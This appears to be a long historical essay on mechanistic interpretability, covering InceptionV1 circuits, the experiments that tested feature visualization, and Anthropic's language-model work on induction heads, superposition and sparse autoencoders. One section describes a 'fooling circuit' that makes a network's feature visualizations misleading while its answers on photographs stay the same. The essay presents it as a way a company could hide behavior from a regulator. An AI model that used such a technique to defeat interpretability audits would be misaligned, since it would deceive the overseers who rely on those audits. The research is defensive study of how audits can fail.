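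The essay cites much of the previous decade's vision research for its claim about features, including the work of Erhan, Simonyan, Zeiler and Fergus, and the MIT group that counted concept detectors. It also says that all the team's work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Mordvintsev. *Curve Detectors* traces hints of its subject to pictures that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013. The earlier papers mostly lacked the essay's second claim. They showed what units respond to but seldom traced a unit's behavior to individual weights.

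Neuroscientists had proposed circuits for vision decades earlier. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published a study of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They showed the cats bars and edges of light at different angles, and found cells that responded only near a particular angle. They proposed that cells with small round receptive fields lying in a row could feed a cell that responds to a bar, and that several such cells could feed another that responds to the bar over a range of positions. The second step loosely resembles the dog-head circuit, which also builds tolerance by combining separate cases. Hubel and Wiesel had to infer the connections from the cells' responses, while Olah's team could read and change every weight in their model.

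The team borrowed its methods directly from this tradition. Olah and colleagues cite Hubel and Wiesel for the use of dataset examples, synthetic images and tuning curves, which plot a cell's response as one property of the stimulus changes. They cite later studies of monkeys as evidence of curve detectors in animals. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond slightly more if short lines stick out from the curve. A team that ran something like feature visualization on a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex got a similar image, a circular shape with lines sticking outward. *Curve Detectors* treats this as weak evidence, which seems right because it comes from one neuron.

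Neuroscientists also influenced the work in person. In the essay's acknowledgments, the team thanked Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about their failure to use tuning curves and about the importance of families of neurons. Both became central to the study of curves. The team also thanked Bruno Olshausen, a pioneer of sparse coding. Before the essay came out, Olah had presented its ideas at a neuroscience center, two machine learning institutes and a workshop on data visualization. The team took the name "circuit motifs", for wiring patterns that recur across circuits, from systems biology, where researchers look for such patterns in networks of genes. Cammarata had introduced that connection.

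### Why Olah called the work mechanistic

Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, as he explained in two 2024 posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply skeptical of saliency maps, and shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah wanted a term that would persuade such skeptics to take a second look. At OpenAI, he used it to describe his team's goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

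These are memories from several years later, but evidence from the time supports them. Adebayo's tests of saliency maps came out in 2018, the year Olah began studying weights. In his 2020 CVPR slides, Olah asked whether people could reverse engineer neural networks and noted that interpretability research generally didn't aim to do so. The word "mechanistic" was a technical description before it became the name of a movement. *Zoom In* uses it this way in its notes on author contributions, which describe Olah as beginning by trying to understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights.

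Saphra and Wiegreffe note that language-processing researchers had occasionally used "mechanisms" to mean the algorithm inside a network, an idea that goes back to work on vision and neural circuits in the 1970s. They think the circuits approach was crucial and new in computer vision because interpretability there mostly meant saliency maps, whereas language-processing researchers were already studying internal representations and individual neurons.

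The name came out of an argument among machine learning researchers about whether interpretability was any good. The colleague on the walk doubted that the work was rigorous, and a warning about advanced AI would not have addressed that doubt.

### A natural science of networks

Olah and colleagues made the same case for rigor at greater length in the essay. They drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished fields that share assumptions and methods from fields that don't. Interpretability seemed to them to be the second kind, because researchers didn't agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Researchers trained in deep learning wanted a benchmark to score each method, while those trained in human-computer interaction wanted to test whether methods helped users.

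The team proposed a third standard, taken from natural science: researchers would study a network somewhat as biologists study an organism, making claims that an experiment could refute. A benchmark or a user study can show that an explanation is useful without showing that it is true, and a clean saliency map might pass either test while being uninformative. Claims about an entire network are hard to test, but a circuit is small enough that anyone who understands it should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Each claim about a circuit covers very little, however. The team hoped that researchers could eventually reduce statements about a whole model's behavior to statements about circuits, but it had not yet shown how.

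AI safety is not part of this argument. The essay never mentions advanced AI acting against people's intentions, and it comes closest to the subject when it refers to models "of particular societal importance." None of its 44 references is a work on AI risk. *Curve Detectors* likewise says that the team studied curves to understand neural networks better. It suggests using the channels to trace curves in images, which is useful in aerial imaging, self-driving cars and medicine, though the team doubted that its prototype could beat existing algorithms.

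Four months before *Zoom In* was published, Olah had endorsed Hubinger's account of how the same research might make advanced AI safer. The essay's acknowledgments thank the vision and machine learning researchers Yosinski, Clune and Szegedy, as well as three people concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Hubinger, Filan and Dewey. *Zoom In* gave both groups the same reasons to read it, and a vision researcher could accept or reject its three claims without having any opinion about AI risk.

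## How vision researchers tested and reused the methods, 2020 to 2026

The circuits team used feature visualizations to label the channels of InceptionV1 and backed its most important labels with other evidence. In October 2020, seven months after *Zoom In*, a group at the University of Tübingen published the first of several experiments on how much these visualizations help people understand a network.

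### Synthetic pictures against photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict how channels of InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN), would respond. Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly excited a channel and one that barely did, and had to say which was which. As a guide, they also saw reference images that excited the channel most and least. These were synthetic images made with the 2017 method in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

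In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. They reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. The team had included photographs only as a simple baseline and was surprised that they helped more than the synthetic pictures.

The synthetic pictures did not do significantly better for channels that the researchers had picked for their clarity than for random ones. This is some reassurance for readers who suspected that published pictures were unrepresentative. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and novices, so unfamiliarity with the pictures doesn't explain the result. With nine strong and nine weak references per trial, the gap in the second experiment was even wider, at 91% against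 72%.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the images being judged were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the claim in *Feature Visualization* that synthetic images are better at separating what excites a channel from what merely appears beside it.

Questions from reviewers and audiences about the first study led the group to run a second test. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies. They covered part of each copy with a 90×90-pixel square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel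 more. For example, someone who knew that a channel detected dogs' eyes, and not whole dogs, should do well at this.

More than 300 crowdworkers took part, and the main analysis covers 50 in each of five groups:

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

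The synthetic pictures helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. The two lead authors took the test and scored only slightly higher than the crowdworkers. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible, without looking at any references, scored about 63%.

The square limited the test because it could not separate overlapping features, such as an ear and its fur. Some trials were also hard because the two squares had similar effects. These problems may have lowered everyone's scores, but if synthetic pictures isolate causes much better than photographs do, they should still have shown some advantage.

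### Whether newer networks are easier to understand

In 2019 Olah expected networks to become easier to understand as they approached human ability, partly because InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet. The Tübingen researchers had similar reasons to hope that scale would help. Larger networks might have enough units to give each feature its own, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

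*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 to one with about 13 times as many parameters. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images. Two were vision transformers, which adapt the design of modern language models to images. The team repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units with more than 1,900 crowdworkers.

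With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. Photographs again helped people more than synthetic pictures did in every network where the team compared them. The team made no synthetic pictures for the transformers because researchers had no generally accepted way to do so. Synthetic pictures were more helpful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary counterpart, but photographs were still far better.

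The team then made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the photographs that activated a unit most and least with slightly less extreme ones, from about the top 1% of activations at the strong end. Scores with photographs fell sharply, and scores with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance. This is probably the more serious result, because people who could recognize the images that activated a unit most still knew little about its ordinary behavior. In its work on curve detectors, the circuits team had tried to avoid this problem by examining images at many levels of activation.

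These results are evidence against the rising part of Olah's curve, at least for image networks from InceptionV1 onward. They don't contradict his original comparison, because AlexNet was not among the nine networks tested. They also concern only single units. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that features might be spread over several units, so a large network could contain clear features even if its individual units are confusing.

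Applying the same test to all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. The team therefore released its data so that others could develop automatic measures of interpretability.

### How a network can fake its pictures

Members of the same group also worked with Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who had led the work on concept vectors. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone could change a network's feature visualizations without changing how it handles photographs.

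They added what they called a fooling circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose D is the activation of a unit for donuts and F that of a unit for feathers. A small added classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a feature visualization search, which is an easy distinction because such a search begins with noise. The circuit then amounts to

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

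A = B + C

where k is a large number. With k = 100, the new unit A behaves as follows:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search image with feathers | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search image with a donut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Unit A detects feathers in photographs, but a search for the image that excites it most produces a donut. The team used copies of this circuit to make the search produce a picture of a different class for every unit in the last layer. The added classifier's occasional mistakes lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, which needs no classifier, the team made the search produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet, without any loss of accuracy.

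This matters for the kind of auditing that Olah had hoped interpretability would allow. Geirhos and colleagues imagined a company that wanted to hide part of its model's behavior from a regulator, and concluded that a third party could not rely on these pictures. They did not know whether anyone would try this, and they did not show that ordinary training produces such circuits.

They therefore also tested an unaltered InceptionV1, in the spirit of Adebayo's checks on saliency maps. They made a picture for a class such as "cat", ran it through the network and compared its activations in each layer with those of cat photographs. They scaled the similarity so that 1 was typical of two photographs from the same class and 0 was typical of photographs from different classes. The pictures scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network evidently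 reached the "cat" score for these pictures largely through different activations from those it used for photographs.

That is a serious problem for pictures of whole classes. It is weaker evidence about curve detectors, because they are only a few layers from the pixels and the circuits team had also tested them with drawn curves and by reading the weights. The researchers chose the last layer because they knew for certain what its units were supposed to detect.

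Their last argument was mathematical. Suppose one unit computes x and another computes x¹⁰, for inputs between 0 and 1. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so a search for the input that gives the highest or lowest output finds the same input for both units. But at x = 0.8 the first outputs 0.8 and the second only about 0.11. Someone who had seen only the extremes could not tell whether a unit's output at 0.8 was closer to its maximum or its minimum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem applies to neural networks in general, even when a function is known never to decrease. The extremes guarantee a correct answer only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

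The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that pictures from trained networks are usually misleading. The team advised researchers to use feature visualizations to form hypotheses, confirm them in other ways, and always look at images from the dataset as well. Olah's group had already recommended that last precaution, and Olah commented on the team's work before publication.

### Better pictures for larger networks

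Other vision researchers tried to improve the pictures. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the 2017 method gave nearly unreadable results for large modern networks. That method treats an image as a sum of waves and makes the broad ones grow faster, but the search can still strengthen the fine ones. In pictures made for a vision transformer, the fine waves were much stronger than in photographs.

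Fel's team removed that possibility. An image can be written roughly as

image = Σ r × cos(wave + φ)

where r is the strength of each wave and φ its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The new method, MACO, fixes every r at its average value in ImageNet photographs and searches only for the phases. If a broad wave has a strength of 10 and a fine one a strength of 1, the search can slide the fine wave sideways but never amplify it. The idea came from experiments on human vision, in which people relied more on phase than on strength to recognize objects.

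The team tested its pictures on other classifiers. For pictures made from a ResNet, VGG16 recognized the intended class 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the 2017 method. For a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%. The team also repeated the Tübingen test with covered photographs, using 174 participants and three networks. People predicted the networks' responses significantly better with MACO pictures than with the older ones. The older pictures did not help significantly more than no pictures.

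The older pictures had helped slightly in 2021, but that study used hidden channels of InceptionV1, while this one used output units of other networks. More importantly, Fel's team did not include photographs as references. Its study therefore shows an improvement on the 2017 method, but not that synthetic pictures now work as well as photographs, which had outperformed them in Tübingen.

Fel and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something unnatural, a picture may have to look unnatural to reveal it, and a method that fixes the strength of every wave may hide it. They proposed using their pictures alongside other methods. For example, they combined MACO with matrix factorization, which *Building Blocks* had used to group channels, and published the resulting concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The program of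 the eXCV Workshop (2025), at another major vision conference, lists a newer method called VITAL that is meant to make the pictures easier to understand.

### Sparse autoencoders return to InceptionV1

None of these improvements solved the circuits team's other problem, polysemantic channels. Researchers had meanwhile begun to use sparse autoencoders to separate mixed features in language models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton, of the San Francisco company Cellware Labs, applied them to the five early layers that the circuits team had studied most. An autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as

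x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is the direction of a feature, each f is how active that feature is, and most of the f's are zero for any one image.

Gorton's clearest example was channel 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features. Two detected one curve each, but the third still detected both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on active features. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the circuits team's guess that the channel was a case of superposition. It also shows that the features a researcher finds depend partly on the penalty they choose.

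The circuits team had tried and failed to categorize channel 44 of an earlier layer. The autoencoder separated it into detectors for changes in brightness, color contrast and more complex patterns. Gorton also found curve detectors at angles where the original family of channels had gaps, and confirmed them with the circuits team's drawn curves. This is good evidence because the angle of a drawn curve is known in advance. Gorton presented the other results as examples and did not claim to have tested systematically how common they were.

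A follow-up experiment showed that Gorton's main autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b had missed features spread across branches of the module. Gorton had trained each autoencoder on filters of only one size, expecting most features to stay within one such branch. But in an autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work but concluded that researchers still lacked an overview of the network.

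Gorton called the circuits thread the "original project of mechanistic interpretability" and thanked Olah for discussions. So the return to InceptionV1 directly continued the circuits work, using a tool that had recently proved useful on language models. It did not come from one of the academic vision groups that had been testing feature visualization.

### How vision researchers placed the work

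Those academic groups treated feature visualization as part of their own field. Borowski and colleagues traced it from Erhan's 2009 report through the work of Mahendran, Vedaldi, Nguyen and Mordvintsev to Olah's 2017 article, *Feature Visualization*. They also cited *Zoom In* as a prominent defense of the view that features can be understood. They asked Olah technical questions in Distill's Slack chat, and in 2021 Ludwig Schubert, who co-wrote the 2017 article, helped them in the same way. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents MACO again, credits the Clarity team with making feature visualization popular.

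Academic vision researchers were testing the circuits team's main tool within months and discussing it with the people who had made it. This complicates the history that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) give in *Unboxing the Black Box*. They write that mechanistic interpretability began with vision models, that most of its early research appeared on blogs and forums, and that it developed separately from other interpretability methods. That separation may have been real for language research.

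These researchers' reasons were mostly those of explainable AI, the broader effort to make automated decisions understandable. Borowski's team mentioned European data protection law, which gives people a right to an explanation under some conditions. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability a branch of explainable AI and compared it to early research on the visual cortex. They hoped it would satisfy curiosity and make AI trustworthy enough for high-stakes uses. *Don't trust your eyes* comes closest to the concerns of AI safety. It opens by citing a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but it uses the letter mainly for its list of desirable qualities, such as being interpretable and robust.

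The Tübingen group's funding changed more than its reasons for doing the research. In its studies published in 2020 and 2021, the group acknowledged German public funders and, in 2021, a US intelligence research agency. In both 2023 papers, Wieland Brendel, a senior member of the group, also acknowledged money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. The group had chosen its subject and designed its main experiment before it first acknowledged that support.

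By 2025 vision researchers were also using the term "mechanistic interpretability". At that year's CVPR conference, eight researchers ran a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*. They posted their proposal, *The first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, on Manifund, a funding site that many AI safety projects use. They knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a vision conference.

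The proposal's 21 references suggest different origins for the field than Gorton's account does. Network Dissection and the paper by Zeiler and Fergus come first. The only work cited from Olah's team is a 2021 Distill article on an image network that had also learned from text, and neither *Feature Visualization* nor *Zoom In* appears. Several organizers had studied or worked with David Bau or Antonio Torralba, who had both worked on Network Dissection and were among the invited speakers. The references show that these researchers could present mechanistic interpretability to their colleagues almost entirely through vision research, although they are a list of examples and not a history of the field.

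The vision organizers wanted to understand visual intelligence and to reduce bias, harmful content and hallucination in systems used for health care, driving and security. They did not mention AI that might act against people's intentions. They thought vision had fallen behind because language research was more closely connected to safety and companies dealt with safety problems when they built large language models. The organizers of ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* reported that a general workshop on the subject at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025 drew more than 600 people. The vision organizers described such events as mostly about language models.

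Newer vision research has moved well beyond InceptionV1. The CVPR 2025 program included Prisma, an open-source toolkit for studying image and video models. A paper in the 2026 proceedings of CVPR's *5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* examined whether cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders, could stand in for a vision transformer's activations. A group at Goethe University Frankfurt studies where models that combine images and text store an object's location by switching off parts of those models. The group draws on cognitive neuroscience for its idea of a good mechanistic explanation.

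The CVPR workshop returned in June 2026 under a new title, *How Do Vision Models Work*. Its organizers widened the subject from mechanistic analysis to a general science of how vision models learn and represent visual information, based on observation, experiment and theory. The circuits team had proposed a similar approach in 2020, studying networks as biologists study organisms.

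## From image models to language models, 2021 to 2026

While vision researchers were running these tests, Olah had moved on to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. He and Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and in 2021 founded Anthropic, whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe. Amodei recalls that the founders made interpretability a central part of the company's direction and "crucially" focused it on language models.

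Amodei wrote this years later, but a paper from the company's first year supports it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave safety as the reason for the research in its opening paragraphs. It said that people keep discovering new and sometimes harmful behaviors in a language model years after its training, and that reverse engineering might explain such problems and perhaps anticipate those of more powerful models. *Zoom In*, published 21 months earlier, had given no such reason. Olah drafted the 2021 paper, and Amodei contributed heavily to its framing. Olah had endorsed similar reasons in 2019, so the new opening may owe more to his new employer and co-authors than to any change in his views.

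Olah is the only one of the article's 25 authors who also co-wrote *Zoom In*. Goh and Cammarata, his colleagues on the image work, appear in the acknowledgments, as do the safety researchers Hubinger and Christiano. The project also benefited from the language models the company trained and from Garcon, a tool that let researchers examine the activations of models of any size. Elhage led Garcon's development.

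Distill had been on hiatus since July 2021, so Anthropic published the work on its own website as the Transformer Circuits thread. The earliest entry in RSS Parrot's automated copy of the thread's feed is the 2020 Distill series, with a note that the new research "builds heavily" on it. The thread kept Distill's practice of publishing comments and replications alongside articles.

### The residual stream

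A language model predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model converts each token into a long list of numbers. Modern language models are transformers, which alternate two types of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately, with neurons much like those of an image network. A final step converts the numbers into a score for each possible next token.

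Each layer adds its output to the numbers already there instead of replacing them:

numbers at a token = initial numbers + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

Elhage and colleagues called this running sum the residual stream. Because it is only a sum, they could calculate how strongly any layer directly affects a much later one. Suppose an early unit adds (2, 1) to the stream each time its activation rises by 1, and a later unit weights the same two numbers by 3 and −1. The early unit's direct effect on the later one is then 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, whatever the layers in between add. The circuits team had multiplied weights in the same way for InceptionV1's bottlenecks, where the ReLU in the middle made the result inexact. The residual stream has no ReLU, but it does have a rescaling step, which Elhage and colleagues left out of their equations.

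The residual stream also carries information between far more neurons than it has numbers per token. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the 25 earlier layers therefore have 100 times that many neurons, and so do the 25 later layers. The team expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret, and studied the weights that connect to it instead.

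Elhage and colleagues also simplified the problem by training small transformers without MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They called this omission a major weakness and said they had had much less success understanding MLP layers.

### Where to look and what to copy

An attention layer consists of several heads that work independently. For the token at position i, a head assigns a weight A to each token j up to that point, and adds a weighted sum to the residual stream:

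Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ)

added at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Each x is the list of numbers at a token, and each W is a matrix of learned weights. The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The product W_QᵀW_K determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_O W_V determines what it copies from them. Programmers normally calculate this in a different, faster order. The rewritten version gives the same answer but lets a researcher study the two products separately.

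In a transformer with a single attention layer, both parts of an attention head can be expanded into tables with an entry for every pair of tokens. Each entry links two tokens, which anyone can read, whereas the circuits team could interpret a weight in InceptionV1 only after working out what the channels at both ends detected. The tables are difficult to study because of their size, since a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each one 2.5 billion entries.

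The largest entries showed that most heads were copying, and they also exposed errors. One head raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its attention depends on both "keep" and the current word, but the words it favors depend only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such mistakes, and the weights show why they happen. This is a good result for reverse engineering, though the model was tiny and the mistakes were trivial.

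### Induction heads

A transformer with two attention layers is more powerful because it can use earlier patterns in a text to predict the next token. If the text contains A B C and then A again, for example, it can guess that B comes next. A head in the first layer always attends to the previous token and adds a record of it to the stream. A head in the second layer, which the team called an induction head, looks for a position whose record matches the current token.

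| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Record of the previous token | none | A | B | C |
| Match with the current token, A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The scores of 4 and 0 are invented, and the softmax converts them into the weights in the last row. The head then copies the tokens it attends to by raising their scores as the next word. If full attention adds 5 to a token's score, B gains about 4.7, A about 0.2 and C about 0.1. The head matches the current A against each position's record of the previous token, so it attends to the B after the first A rather than to the first A itself. In a one-layer model, these records don't exist yet when the head computes its attention.

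The rule works for any A and B. To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave the model random tokens repeated three times, so knowledge of language could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The weights also had the mathematical signature of matching in one part and copying in the other. The team later learned that a software bug had affected one diagram. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is somewhat more complicated than the one above.

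### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might explain most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to better predict later parts. They measured this ability as the drop in average prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. They compared their indirect approach to how neuroscientists learn about a brain region from its development and from injuries to it.

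"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, from a score of less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A score of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on average, late in a text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The change caused a visible bump in the curve of overall error. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

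The timing alone could be misleading. Perhaps the models had just learned to combine layers, and this produced induction heads along with other mechanisms that did most of the work. The team therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix in information from the preceding position:

new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The key is what a head compares with the current token, and training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. This change makes one layer enough for induction. One-layer models with the change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This weakens the alternative explanation for small models, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine.

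They also removed heads one at a time and found that in small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, for which they had mostly correlations and a few examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head also attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another was tested on lists of phrases like "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number encodes the type of phrase, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type.

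Olsson and colleagues described their evidence for large models as circumstantial. Other researchers reproduced the basic findings on induction heads and have since studied how these heads form. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they emerge more slowly when the context is longer.

### A theory of superposition

Elhage and colleagues had left out the MLPs because the neurons in them were so hard to understand. Amodei remembers that the team found a few neurons with clear meanings, but that most responded to unrelated words and concepts. The circuits team had suggested in 2020 that networks store more features than they have neurons, but had shown this in only one circuit, which detected cars.

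Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show when this happens. They invented the data, so they knew what the features were. Each network had to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², added up over all features and examples

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. A network can store only the first feature, or it can store the first as +1 and the second as −1. In the second scheme, (1, 0) becomes 1, which the output step turns into (1, −1), and the ReLU restores (1, 0). The network recovers (0, 1) in the same way. But if both features are present, they cancel out and the network recovers neither.

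The better choice depends on how often the features occur. Suppose they are equally important, either fully present or absent, and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. A network that represents only the first feature does best by always outputting the second feature's average, p, which gives an expected loss of p(1 − p). The shared scheme fails only when both features are present, which gives an expected loss of 2p².

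| p | Keep only one feature | Store both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Storing both is better whenever p is below one third. In the team's experiments, the features could take any value from 0 to 1, but the trained networks showed the same kind of sharp switch between strategies.

Networks that had to store five features in two numbers kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, arranged in opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, with the directions forming a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, activating one feature at strength 1 also produces 0.31 at each of its neighbors and −0.81 at each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and adding a small negative constant before the ReLU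 can remove the 0.31s.

Other toy networks had neurons with their own ReLU. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. This helps explain why the circuits team could interpret so much of InceptionV1 one neuron at a time but still found channels that made no sense.

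As superposition formed, the toy networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, because many small changes to other features could add up and disturb an important one. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to claim that this explains adversarial examples in real networks. Their experiments prove that training can produce superposition, but they thought it very unclear how much else would carry over from such simple networks.

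The team credited its key assumption, that most features are rarely present, to classical vision research on the statistics of natural images. One of the lead contributors, Martin Wattenberg, had worked on concept vectors for image networks.

In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah used the theory to explain why language models have more superposition than image models. A photograph contains many vertical edges, but text might mention a particular person only once in a hundred million tokens. Language also has far more concepts worth representing than ImageNet does.

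In the same talk he explained why superposition mattered for safety. He wanted to be able to say that a model would never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation. To justify that claim, researchers would need to know all of the model's features, including any that are almost never active. He called this goal "ambitious and wild", and thought achieving it depended on solving superposition. But he also said, much as he had in 2019, that the beauty of the structures inside networks motivated him most emotionally.

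### Sparse autoencoders

In *Zoom In*, the circuits team hoped either to train networks without polysemantic neurons or to separate the mixed features in an existing network. Anthropic tried the first approach in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), which used a different activation function to increase the share of neurons that people could understand. The second approach became more influential.

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton later applied to InceptionV1, learn to rewrite a list of activations x as a combination of a few feature directions. They calculate a strength f for each feature, and training reduces a loss:

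f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here x̂ is the copy of x that the autoencoder builds from the strengths and directions. Each direction has a fixed length of 1. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the copy, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features.

If x is (3, 3) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the autoencoder could use the first two at strength 3 each, or the third alone at about 4.24. Both give an accurate copy, but the penalty is 6λ for the first option and 4.24λ for the second. If (3, 3) is a common pattern, training will tend to give it a direction of its own. If the directions could have any length, training could make the penalty very small by making the directions very long and the strengths very small.

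Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used much the same objective in 1996, on small patches of natural photographs. They obtained directions that looked like short edges at various angles, similar to the patterns that excite cells in the visual cortex. They wanted to explain how brains might encode images, not to inspect an artificial network. They also searched for the best strength of each direction separately for each patch, whereas an autoencoder calculates the strengths in one step. Amodei correctly describes the method as an existing technique from signal processing, but one of its best-known early uses was in the study of vision.

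In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which extracted interpretable features from a transformer with one layer. In May 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity* did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. According to Amodei, the company found more than 30 million features in Sonnet and used another AI system to label them. The features included "genres of music that express discontent" and literal or figurative hesitation. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so a complete list of the kind Olah wanted was still far away.

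Researchers could also test a feature by changing its strength. When they amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has divided the activations correctly. Korznikov's team later found that partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as trained ones on interpretability. Barez and colleagues discuss known problems including duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

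### Circuit tracing

Once Anthropic's researchers could extract features, they returned to studying the connections between them. Their March 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, while a transcoder learns to use sparse features to imitate what the MLPs compute. The researchers then graph how these features affect one another as the model answers a particular prompt.

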